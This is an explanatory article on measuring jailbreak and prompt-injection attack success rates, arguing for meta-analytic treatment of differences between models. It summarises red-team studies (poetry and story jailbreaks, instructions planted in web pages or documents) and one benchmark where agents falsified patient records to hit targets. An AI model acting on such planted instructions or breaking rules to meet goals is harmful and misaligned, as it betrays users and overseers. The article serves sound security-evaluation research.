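# Explaining why attack success differs between AI models, instead of reporting an average

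## What is an attack success rate, and what would it mean to explain its variance?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, or attack goals, for which a judge decides that an attack got an AI model to do something it should not. It is the usual measure in research on the security of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests, each altered by the same attack, and the judge counts 30 of the replies as successes, the ASR is 30%. Studies commonly test several models, find a different rate for each, and report the average. They could instead treat the differences between the models as the main finding and look for their causes.

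### Models, attacks and judges

A language model is a program that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train it in stages. During pretraining, it learns the patterns of language and a great deal of knowledge from a vast body of text. Some of that knowledge is dangerous. *Jailbreaking large language models*, an article by pediatricians about the risks of chatbots to young people, traces the harmful material a chatbot can produce back to this stage. The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests with good answers, so that it does what a user asks instead of merely continuing the text. The last stage is safety training. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) describes its intended result as a model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones. In practice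 the last two stages overlap, since the examples that teach a model to follow instructions can include refusals.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in computer security), define this formally. P is the harmful request, T is the change the attacker makes to it, and M is the model. The response is R = M(T(P)), and the jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true. The judge compares the response with the original request P instead of the altered one, because the new wording may hide the harmful intent.

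Prompt injection gives a model instructions that compete with those from the application it runs in. The attacker can type them into the conversation (direct prompt injection) or plant them in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for someone else (indirect prompt injection). The victim of an indirect injection is therefore usually the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists the two types separately in its taxonomy of attacks, which the OECD summarises in its catalogue of AI policies. Here, an attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's goal, such as sending a payment to the wrong recipient.

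The target model is the one under attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also include its settings in the target, such as the developer's standing instructions and the amount of randomness in its replies. They define a judge as anything that maps a request and a response to 0 or 1: a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. A rule is often enough for indirect injection. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a program searches the log of the model's actions for particular values and recipients, and human annotators agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2% of the judgments they checked. It is harder to decide whether a long answer to a harmful question helps a wrongdoer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only when at least four of five judges rule the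 response harmful.

### From a table to one number

Results normally appear in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, which introduces a group of medical language models, has a typical table covering ten attacks. Two of its rows follow, in percent. One is for a general-purpose model from Meta, and the other is for a medical model built on an earlier Meta model. The bottom row adds their mean.

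| Target model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38 | 29 | 17 | 18 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 42 | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 73 | 16 | 19 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 42 | 15 | 4 | 20 |
| Mean of the two | 55.5 | 22.5 | 18 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 42 | 12 | 5.5 | 18.5 |

Averaging each row gives one number per model, averaging each column gives one number per attack, and averaging the whole table gives 18.5%. The two models have similar row averages, but the first attack succeeds almost twice as often on the medical model, and the second almost twice as often on the general one.

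The headline figure is often an average over models, or pooled figure. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports an overall success rate of 94.4%, or 102 of 108 dialogues with three commercial models. The attack worked in all 36 dialogues with each of two models and in 30 of 36 (83.3%) with the third, so none of the models had a rate of 94.4%. Other pooled figures are quoted without naming the models. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when the attacker has ten attempts. Geng and Xu's review of the field puts it at over 90% against unprotected systems. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes prompt-injection success rates as declining over time, which treats them as a single quantity.

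Attack success rates vary widely between models. In *EasyJailbreak* (2024), an early comparison of ten models, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 57% and GPT-4 33%. The 2026 red-team study of Claude models found 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Even among these three recent models from one developer, the highest rate is about three times the lowest. The two studies used different attacks and judges, so comparing their numbers does not measure progress over time.

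### The spread as the finding

An attack's success rate varies from model to model. These rates form a distribution with a centre and a width, and sometimes most of the models cluster at the low and high ends. Anyone who deploys a model faces that model's rate, whatever the average is, and anyone who wants to build a safer model needs to know what makes some models more resistant than others.

A property of the models explains variance in attack success rates to the extent that knowing it helps predict each model's rate. Variance is the average squared distance of the rates from their mean. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on five models and 50% of the time on five others. The mean is 30%, and every model is 20 points away from it. If the first five all had a kind of safety training that the others lacked, knowing a model's training is enough to predict its rate, and no variance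 remains to explain. If each group contains the same mix of models with and without that training, knowing a model's training doesn't help predict its rate. Real cases fall between these two. A property can also account for variance without causing it, because models that share one feature tend to share others.

Heterogeneity means differences between models' true success rates, beyond what chance would produce. A model with a true rate of 30% will usually score between 21% and 39% on a sample of 100 requests, so observed rates of 27% and 33% are no evidence that two models differ. A moderator is a property of a model that is associated with a higher or lower success rate. Size is an obvious candidate, and *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) finds that vulnerability falls steeply with size within two model families.

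Many studies report heterogeneity between models. *EduGuardBench* (2025) gave 801 adversarial prompts to 14 models playing the part of teachers, found large differences and sorted the models into three tiers of safety. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which studies models that review scientific papers, concludes that the effect of prompt injection depends on both the model and the design of the attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models with 250 prompts each and found significant differences at the 5% level in 14 of the 21 possible pairs. The tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, but if the models were all alike, only about one pair would be expected to differ significantly by chance, so chance is an unlikely explanation for 14. A list of pairwise differences doesn't show how widely ASR varies across models or where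 a further model would probably fall. The same study also correlates model size with ASR, which is a first step towards identifying a moderator.

The nearest thing to the position in print concerns a different kind of spread. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report the distribution of an attack's success over its settings, since papers tend to quote the best one. They ran an attack that encodes the harmful request in 36 settings on each of three models:

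| Target model | Best setting | Mean of 36 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% |

Maple and colleagues draw attention to the large gap between the two columns, but the gap between the rows is also large. With the same attack, settings, requests and judge, the best rate ranged from 17% to 81% across models. Their argument for reporting a distribution applies almost unchanged to differences between models.

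### Heterogeneous treatment effects

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences were studying this kind of variation before language models existed. They call the difference that a drug, lesson or policy makes to an outcome a treatment effect, and they call the effect heterogeneous when it varies between groups or settings. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn't Fit All*, the psychologist Niall Bolger points out that the same intervention can have strong effects in some people, weak or no effects in others, and sometimes the opposite of the intended effect. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* describes research on heterogeneity as the study of when, where and for whom a treatment works best or worst.

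*Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution* (Bryan, Tipton and Yeager, 2021) is the best-known manifesto. Behavioural science was then in a crisis of confidence because promising results kept shrinking or vanishing when others repeated the studies. The field had responded mainly by guarding against false positives, which Bryan and colleagues thought missed much of the problem. If an effect varies with people and circumstances, and researchers recruit whichever participants are convenient, results will differ between studies even when all of them are sound.

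Their main example is Opower, a company that told households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. The first evaluation covered 17 field experiments and about 600,000 households, and found that the messages cut energy use by 2% on average. When the programme spread to another 8 million households, the average effect became markedly smaller. Hunt Allcott, the economist who did both evaluations, attributed the drop to differences between the communities. Those that joined first were richer and more environmentally minded, with larger homes and easy savings to make, such as on a heated swimming pool. The first sample was so large that its result is unlikely to have been a false positive, and each average was about right for the households it covered.

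The moderators also helped suggest how the comparison might work. It may remind people of values they already hold, or it may motivate only easy sacrifices. Either guess could lead to an experiment, which the 2% figure alone would not have done. Bryan and colleagues contrast Opower, where Allcott could use only the data the company had, with a national study of a short online lesson teaching teenagers that intelligence can grow. The study's designers drew a random sample of US high schools, deliberately included more of the schools where they expected weak effects, and fixed their analysis in advance. The lesson worked only where the norms among pupils supported its message.

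In AI security, the attack corresponds to the treatment, and the target models correspond to the households or schools. If an attack's inventors test it on four small, freely available models, those models are like Opower's first communities. Chouldechova and colleagues make a comparison with medicine. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, those figures describe the patients in the trial, and any claim about other patients is an inference.

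The parallel is loose in places, and Bryan and colleagues confined their own claims to behavioural science and policy. An ASR is an outcome, not an effect. A model that complies with 25% of plain harmful requests and 30% of disguised ones has barely reacted to the disguise, while a model that goes from 0% to 30% has reacted a lot, yet both have an ASR of 30%. Measuring the effect also requires the rate for plain requests, which *JailMeter* (2026) includes for each of its 12 target models. This is easier to do with models than with people, because researchers can give the same model the same request with and without the attack, whereas no patient can take a drug and go without it at the same time. Sampling is harder with models. There are few of them, many are closely related, and nobody has drawn a random sample of them, as researchers can with schools.

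### The state of meta-analysis

Meta-analysis uses statistical methods to combine the results of separate studies, and its random-effects version estimates how much the true effects differ between studies. It is the natural tool for explaining why attack success rates vary, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a formal meta-analysis of them. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, mentions in its summary meta-analyses that link success rates on single prompts to model capability, but the summary does not name any. Because no single body of work makes the full case for explaining the variance, the case is assembled here from experiments on attacks, measurement theory, medical statistics and behavioural science.

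There are many reviews. Geng and Xu cover 128 studies of prompt injection. *Jailbreaking LLMs*, a survey of work from 2022 to 2025, reports success rates of 90 to 99% for advanced automated attacks on models with freely available weights, and 80 to 94% for attacks on proprietary models through their public interfaces. Such ranges come from headline results. They are not weighted by study size or quality, and they include no estimate of how much of the variation is due to chance. In another *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, updated 2026) sorted 272 studies collected up to May 2026 by type of attack, defence and weakness. They did not pool the success rates but ran their own experiment with 11 target models, 20 attacks and three automated judges.

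Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an ASR depends on the target model, the sample of requests, the judge and the setup of the attacker's tools, as well as on the attack itself. Studies differ in all of these, so many published comparisons of ASRs, they say, compare things that aren't comparable. The judge alone can outweigh the other factors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks in less common languages at 96.0% by keyword matching and at 2.7% with a language model as judge. A random-effects model fitted to such numbers would estimate their spread, but much of that spread could come from disagreement between judges.

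Comparing models within one study avoids much of this, since every model faces the same requests and the same judge. An early attempt, *Systematically Analyzing Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Diverse LLM Architectures* (Benjamin, Braca and colleagues, 2024), used regression to relate the vulnerability of 36 models to their properties. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) comes closer to the statistics of meta-analysis. It fits a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effects of named factors together with random variation between groups, to 20,812 simulated attacks on five target models. Adding the target model's identity to the regression raised the variance of its predictions from 0.228 to 0.293, while adding the instruction template and the area of risk instead raised it only to 0.243. The target's identity therefore provides information about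 success beyond the named factors, but five models are too few to show which of their properties matter.

Researchers already apply the full method to other behaviour of language models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combines 12 estimates of how models compare with human persuaders. The pooled difference is almost zero (0.023 standard deviations), but sampling error cannot account for 76% of the variance between the estimates. The average alone would suggest that models and people persuade equally well, hiding the disagreement between the estimates. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) has a design closer to what a study of attack success would need. It covers 126 configurations of AI coding agents, each pairing a language model with the software that runs it. It treats each configuration as a separate study, estimates how much the effects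 differ, and tests whether the model family or the surrounding software accounts for the differences. Applying this design to target models would require a table like the ones above and the number of requests behind each cell.

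## What does an average across models conceal?

An average attack success rate of 20% could mean that every model fails against about 20% of attacks, or that one model in five always fails and the rest never do. In the first case all the models need work, while in the second a buyer can avoid the problem by choosing a different model. Many papers that report an average also give each model's rate, so readers can often tell which case applies.

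### Thirty-six models, four prompts

In October 2024, Benjamin and colleagues tried four prompts on each of the 36 models then available on a public testing site. Each prompt asked for the same kind of malicious program under a different innocent pretext. The researchers call these prompt injections, but they are jailbreaks by the definitions above. The lead researcher, a security specialist, judged whether the resulting code was usable. The prompts succeeded in 81 of 144 tests (56%). Their individual success rates were similar, at 53%, 53%, 58% and 61% of the models.

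Suppose all 36 models were equally vulnerable, so that each prompt had a 56% chance of success on each model, regardless of whether the other prompts succeeded. The number of successes per model would behave like the number of heads in four tosses of a slightly biased coin. All four prompts would succeed on about 10% of the models (0.56⁴). The table compares the results expected under this assumption with the actual results.

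| Successful prompts out of four | Models expected if all were alike | Models observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 13.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 10 |

If the models were equally vulnerable, two successful attacks out of four would have been the most common result, but it was the rarest. All four attacks succeeded against ten models (28%), compared with an expected three or four. Ten or more would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Differences between the prompts can't explain the excess, since using each prompt's own success rate instead of the overall 56% still predicts that all four would succeed against about 10% of models.

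The assumption must therefore be wrong, most likely because the models were not equally vulnerable. If some models give in easily and others rarely do, a model that fails one test will probably fail the next, and results cluster at the two ends of the table. The paper's correlations fit this explanation, since they are positive for all six pairs of prompts, ranging from 0.28 to 0.71. But all four prompts asked for the same kind of program. A model whose developer never trained it to refuse that request would fail all four, even if it refused most others. The counts therefore show that the models differ in how they handle this kind of request, but not necessarily in their overall security.

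To look for the cause, Benjamin and colleagues considered each model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), and its type, such as chat or coding. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict whether at least one prompt would succeed against a model. The predictions were 86% accurate. But at least one prompt succeeded against 31 of the 36 models, also 86%, so predicting "vulnerable" every time would have been just as accurate. The coefficients were -0.34 for size and -0.02 for type, and Benjamin and colleagues concede that neither property seems to drive vulnerability strongly.

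Heverin, Benjamin and colleagues also used a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It gave model size an importance of 0.75 and model type an importance of 0.25. Such scores normally add up to 1, so they show how much each factor contributed relative to the other, but not how well the two together predicted attack success. They also don't show whether larger models did better or worse. The conference version, *Systematically Analysing Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Diverse LLM Architectures* (March 2025), nevertheless gives size the primary role and describes smaller models as generally more prone to attack.

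These 36 models could hardly have supported that conclusion. The regression had only five examples of a model that resisted every prompt, and it treated a model that failed once the same as one that failed four times. Size barely varied, since 26 of the models had between 6.7 and 8 billion parameters and only three had more. Many of the models were also closely related. Six were versions of Meta's Llama 3 or 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and some of those were compressed copies. Copies share their training and tend to fail together, so they add less information than unrelated models would.

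### Ten models, six zeros

Models differed more sharply in a February 2026 test. For *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues sent 94 prompts to each of ten freely available models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

| Target model | Successes out of 94 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 | 71.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32 | 34.0% |
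| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 | 30.9% |
| Six others | 0 each | 0% |

The mean of the ten rates is 19.9%, but the median is zero, and no model comes within ten points of the mean. The mean also hides an obvious lead on why the rates differ. The four models with nonzero rates all have fewer than 2 billion parameters, while the six with rates of zero all have at least 3 billion, though size itself may not be the cause.

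*INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, tests indirect prompt injection against AI agents and reports almost the same average success rate, 19.6%, but a different spread. Attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time against its most vulnerable model, a light version of Gemini 3.1, compared with 33.8% against GPT-4o-mini and 8.4% against Claude Haiku 4.5. From the averages alone, the two groups of models would seem equally secure.

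The six zeros need checking because they depend on how Jaiswal and colleagues labelled success. A separate language model classified each response by whether it complied with the attack, and people then reviewed some of the labels and corrected the mistakes they found. Empty replies counted as "not vulnerable", and two of the six models, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, often returned them. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the empty replies to a safety mechanism that blocks the reply before the model starts writing. That is possible, but a software fault would produce the same result. Without those two models, the mean would be 24.9%.

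The same paper also tested 73 longer jailbreak prompts, but on only six of the models, because others had produced missing replies, timeouts and interruptions. One of the six, Qwen3 4B, did not complete a single response, so the absence of successful attacks against it does not measure its safety. None of the 94 earlier prompts had succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B, but 36 of the 73 longer ones did.

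*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) ran into the same problem with 13 models that read web pages containing planted instructions. The attacks rarely worked when the pages were in raw form, but in many cases the model had failed before producing anything usable. Mistral 7B was one of the models that produced no output, yet attacks on a Mistral 7B model succeeded 83.8% of the time in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which hid instructions in documents used to write compliance reports. The attacks were different, and the version of the model may have been too, so this doesn't prove that the zero success rate against Mistral 7B is wrong. But it makes it risky to treat that zero as a fixed property of the model. An average of the ten rates counts a refusal, a blocked reply and a possible crash as the same good result.

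### Three models that give medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports a 94.4% attack success rate across three models, each tested in 36 dialogues. The attacks succeeded in every dialogue with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. All three were small, cheap models that were already old when the study appeared in December 2025.

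So few dialogues leave each model's true rate uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The textbook formula assumes that the error in the estimate follows a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that this assumption is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For 36 successes out of 36, the formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, as if three dozen dialogues had proved that the attack can never fail. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives more sensible results:

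| Dialogues | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 83.3% | 68% to 92% |
| Each of the other two | 36 of 36 | 100% | 90% to 100% |
| All three pooled | 102 of 108 | 94.4% | 88% to 97% |

The pooled interval is the narrowest of the three, but it contains none of the rates observed for individual models. More tests of the same three models would narrow the interval further around an average that matches none of their individual rates.

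Even the interval for Claude 3 Haiku is probably too narrow, because the 36 dialogues were 12 medical scenarios run three times each, and repeating a scenario adds less information than writing a new one. All six of the attack's failures came from three scenarios. The model refused every time to recommend thalidomide, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant patient, and it refused to recommend an opioid in three of six attempts across two scenarios about coughs. If each scenario counts as a single observation, the interval runs from roughly 55% to 95%.

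How much the models differ also depends on when in the conversation they are measured. The pooled rate of 94.4% is from the fourth turn, when the model makes its main recommendation. In the fifth, the patient asks whether the treatment is safe. By the sixth, the pooled rate had fallen to 69.4%, with Gemini at 86.1%, GPT-4o-mini at 83.3% and Claude at 38.9%. The gap between the most and least vulnerable models had grown from 17 points to 47. Part of the apparent similarity at the fourth turn was a ceiling effect, because two of the models failed every time and the rate couldn't show any difference between them.

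### How the choice of models sets the average

Adding a model with an attack success rate of *r* to *k* models that average *A* moves the average by (*r* - *A*)/(*k* + 1). Adding two models with rates of 80% to the test by Jaiswal and colleagues would raise its mean from 19.9% to 29.9%, although none of the original ten had become less safe. Leaving models out would change the mean just as much, since the four smallest models average 49.7% and the other six average zero.

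Researchers seldom choose models by a rule that would give the average a clear meaning. Benjamin and colleagues tested the models that one website offered, so the 8-billion-parameter Llama models made up a sixth of their average. An unweighted average of whatever models were available doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed across all use of those models. That estimate would require weighting each model's success rate by how heavily people use it.

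A study of 25 models shows how much the choice can matter. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) tested harmful requests rewritten as verse. Twenty hand-picked poems had an average success rate of 62%, but the rates for individual models ran from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only one model was within five points of the average. The study's own table yields several other averages:

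| Models included | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| All 25 | 62.0% |
| The 8 from OpenAI and Anthropic | 27.5% |
| The other 17 | 78.2% |
| Each of the nine developers counted once | 65.3% |

The same study gave every model 1,200 plain requests and then the same requests as machine-written poems. The average attack success rate rose from 8.1% to 43.1%. It rose by 67.9 points for one DeepSeek model but fell slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2.3% to 0.6%, so the effect did not hold for every model, despite the word "universal" in the paper's title.

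Averages are also hard to compare between studies, because the models usually change too. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a sequel that uses stories instead of poems, reports 71.3% across 26 models and describes the increase from 62% as an escalation. The increase was uneven, since the average for Anthropic's models rose from 30% to 47.5% while the average for Google's stayed at about 87%.

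Changing which models are tested can also make safety appear to improve. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures how much more often a model gives unsafe responses under attack than to the same requests in plain form. The average difference was 19.8 percentage points in the 2025 edition of its jailbreak benchmark and 7.57 points in the edition of October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, warn against reading the fall as improved safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The new edition covers three smaller models and five large ones. The smaller ones average about 21 points, close to the old result, so the large ones must average about zero. Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, perhaps because they recognised the attack or because they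 or the judge failed to decode the altered text. If the edition had covered five smaller models and three large ones, with the same average for each group, the overall average would have been about 13 points.

### When a steady average hides change

Averaging over the same models each time removes this problem, but changes in opposite directions can still cancel out. If an attack's success rate rises from 10% to 30% on one model and falls from 50% to 30% on another, the average stays at 30%, even though the attack now succeeds three times as often on the first model.

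An average can barely change even when individual models change a lot. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) studied misconduct by AI agents without an attacker. It gave older and newer models from nine product families the same 40 tasks, in which they could meet a performance target by breaking a rule, for example by falsifying patient records. The average rate of misconduct was 31.5% for the older models and 32.8% for the newer ones. But the rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT, and fell from 55.6% to 43.8% for Gemini. The two increases are larger than chance would readily explain. The fall for Gemini could be noise, although its violations did become less severe on average.

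Attack success rates can also fall from one model to the next and then rise again. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a single persuasive message succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1. Averaging Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 gives about 4%, nearly ten times Fable 5's rate and about half of Fable 5.1's.

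## How can real differences between models be separated from chance?

Random-effects meta-analysis can estimate how much of the spread in attack success rates is due to chance and how much to real differences between the models. Researchers apply it by treating each target model as they would a clinical trial.

Twelve success rates from *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* serve as an example. In that study, each model received 400 harmful requests wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these rates with formulas explained below.

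| Target model | ASR | Log-odds | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.8% | 0.89 | 0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.6% | 0.65 | 0.011 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.2% | 0.63 | 0.011 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.15 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 41.0% | -0.36 | 0.010 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.4% | -1.08 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.4% | -1.56 | 0.017 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13.4% | -1.87 | 0.022 |
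| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.6% | -1.94 | 0.023 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0% | -1.99 | 0.024 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 9.4% | -2.27 | 0.029 |

The rates average 36.5%. Each rate is the mean of five rounded figures, so it may be off by up to half a point, which is too little to matter here.

### From percentages to log-odds

If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, its odds of success are *p*/(1 - *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has -1.39, and 80% has +1.39.

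Percentages are awkward for measuring spread because they stop at 0 and 100. The standard deviation of the twelve rates is 24 points, so the usual range of two standard deviations either side of the mean would run from -11%, which is impossible, to 84%. A percentage point also matters more near the ends of the scale. A fall from 1.5% to 0.5% removes two-thirds of the successful attacks, while a fall from 51% to 50% removes about 2% of them. On the log-odds scale, which has no limits, the first fall is 1.11 and the second is 0.04.

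The sampling variance is the variance that a model's result would have if researchers repeated the test many times. For a rate measured on *n* responses it is *p*(1 - *p*)/*n*. Near any given rate, converting to log-odds stretches small differences by a factor of 1/(*p*(1 - *p*)), and variances grow by the square of that factor. The sampling variance of the log-odds is therefore

1/(*np*(1 - *p*)).

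For Mixtral, the variance is 1/(400 × 0.41 × 0.59), or about 0.010. The variance is smallest for rates near 50%. Gemini-2.5-Pro has a rate of 9.4%, and its variance is almost three times that of Qwen2.5-7B, although both models received 400 prompts.

### One true rate or many

The simplest way to combine the results is a common-effect model, which assumes that all the models have the same true log-odds, μ. Model *i* then has an observed value of

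*y*ᵢ = μ + *e*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is sampling error. The best estimate of μ is an average that weights each model by the inverse of its sampling variance, *v*ᵢ. For the twelve models it corresponds to an ASR of 40.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 42.1%. Only one of the twelve observed rates lies in that range. The interval is narrow because the calculation treats 4,800 responses as if they all came from a single model.

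In 1986 DerSimonian and Laird, in *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials*, examined eight published medical reviews that had pooled the results of several trials. The reviews had not consistently checked whether the trials agreed with one another. DerSimonian and Laird discussed a random-effects model, which lets the true effects differ:

*y*ᵢ = μ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here μ is the mean of the true log-odds, and *u*ᵢ is model *i*'s true deviation from that mean. The random-effects model assumes that these deviations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², so τ (tau) is the between-model standard deviation. If τ is zero, the random-effects model reduces to the common-effect model.

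The weights also change, from 1/*v*ᵢ to 1/(*v*ᵢ + τ²). When τ is large, testing a model on a few hundred extra prompts adds little information about models in general, so all the models count almost equally. The mean of the twelve log-odds is then about -0.72, which corresponds to an ASR of 33%. This is the rate of a model in the middle of the assumed distribution, and it is lower than the arithmetic mean of 36.5%, which is the share of attacks that succeeded across all twelve models.

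### Testing for differences and measuring them

Cochran's Q is a standard test of whether the results differ by more than chance. It adds up the squared distance of each result from the common-effect mean, after dividing each by its sampling variance:

Q = Σ (*y*ᵢ - *ȳ*)²/*v*ᵢ.

If *k* models all had the same true rate, Q would average about *k* - 1. For twelve models that is 11, and Q would exceed 19.7 only 5% of the time. The actual value is 923, so sampling error cannot account for the differences.

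A large Q is strong evidence that the models differ, but it does not measure how much they differ. If the researchers doubled the number of prompts and got the same rates, Q would double. *From review to synthesis*, a guide to meta-analysis, warns that the significance of Q depends heavily on the size and statistical power of the analysis.

Tau measures how much the models differ, and it can be estimated by subtraction. The variance of the twelve log-odds is 1.397, and their average sampling variance, which is roughly the part due to chance, is 0.016. Subtracting gives an estimate of 1.381 for τ², so tau is about 1.2. A model one tau below the mean has a true ASR of about 13%, and a model one tau above it has about 61%.

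DerSimonian and Laird's own estimate starts from Q. As *Cannons and sparrows* sets out, the formula is

τ² = (Q - (*k* - 1)) / (Σ*w*ᵢ - Σ*w*ᵢ²/Σ*w*ᵢ),

with *w*ᵢ = 1/*v*ᵢ. This gives a tau of 1.08 for the twelve models, slightly lower because the weights favour the models with rates near 50%. There are many other estimators, which Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between-study variance and its uncertainty in meta-analysis*, reviewed. Choosing between them matters less here than having only twelve models. If the true log-odds are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for tau runs from about 0.8 to 2.0.

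The subtraction can also show that there is little or nothing to explain. The same study sent the models the plain harmful requests and calculated how much the jailbreak prompts raised each model's log-odds of failure. In percentage points, the increase ranged from 7.6 for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 59.0 for the smallest Qwen model. But among the six models that the study reached through hosted services, the variance of the increases in log-odds was only 0.054, less than the 0.133 that sampling error alone would produce on average. The estimate of τ² would be negative, so it is set to zero by convention. For the six models that the study ran locally, the variance was 0.103 and the expected sampling error was 0.040, which leaves a τ of about 0.25. The models therefore differed much less in how far the jailbreak prompts raised their log-odds of failure than in how often the attacks succeeded.

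An estimate of zero does not prove that the models react identically. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, point out that such estimates are usually very uncertain and that the true value is unlikely to be exactly zero. With six models and sampling errors this large, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

### Why a high I-squared means little here

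The most popular measure of heterogeneity is I-squared, the share of the observed variance that is not due to sampling error. If *s*² is a typical sampling variance,

I² = τ²/(τ² + *s*²).

For the twelve models this is 1.381/1.397, or 99%. The usual formula, (Q - (*k* - 1))/Q, gives the same result after rounding. The figure depends as much on the number of prompts as on the models, so 99% does not by itself show that the models differ enormously. The table shows how the figure would change with the number of prompts if tau and the mean stayed the same.

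| Prompts per model | Average sampling variance | Tau | I-squared | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.321 | 1.2 | 81% | 3% to 88% |
| 100 | 0.064 | 1.2 | 96% | 3% to 88% |
| 400 | 0.016 | 1.2 | 99% | 3% to 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.2 | over 99.9% | 3% to 88% |

The models differ by the same amount in every row. I-squared rises because the measurements become more precise, while tau and the prediction interval (explained below) stay the same.

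Tiny differences can also produce a high I-squared. If nearly all the models' true rates lay between 31% and 36% (a tau of 0.05), testing each model on 20,000 prompts would give an I-squared of about 92%, higher than the 81% in the first row of the table. Yet the differences between these hypothetical models would be small enough to ignore when choosing one, unlike the differences between the real models.

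Higgins and Thompson introduced I-squared in 2002 because the Q test depends heavily on the number of studies and τ² depends on the scale of the results. In *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, Higgins and López-López (2025) complain that researchers often mistake I-squared for the absolute amount of heterogeneity. They describe it as a measure of inconsistency, meaning roughly how little the studies' confidence intervals overlap. The familiar labels of low, moderate and high for 25%, 50% and 75% were tentative suggestions for randomised trials.

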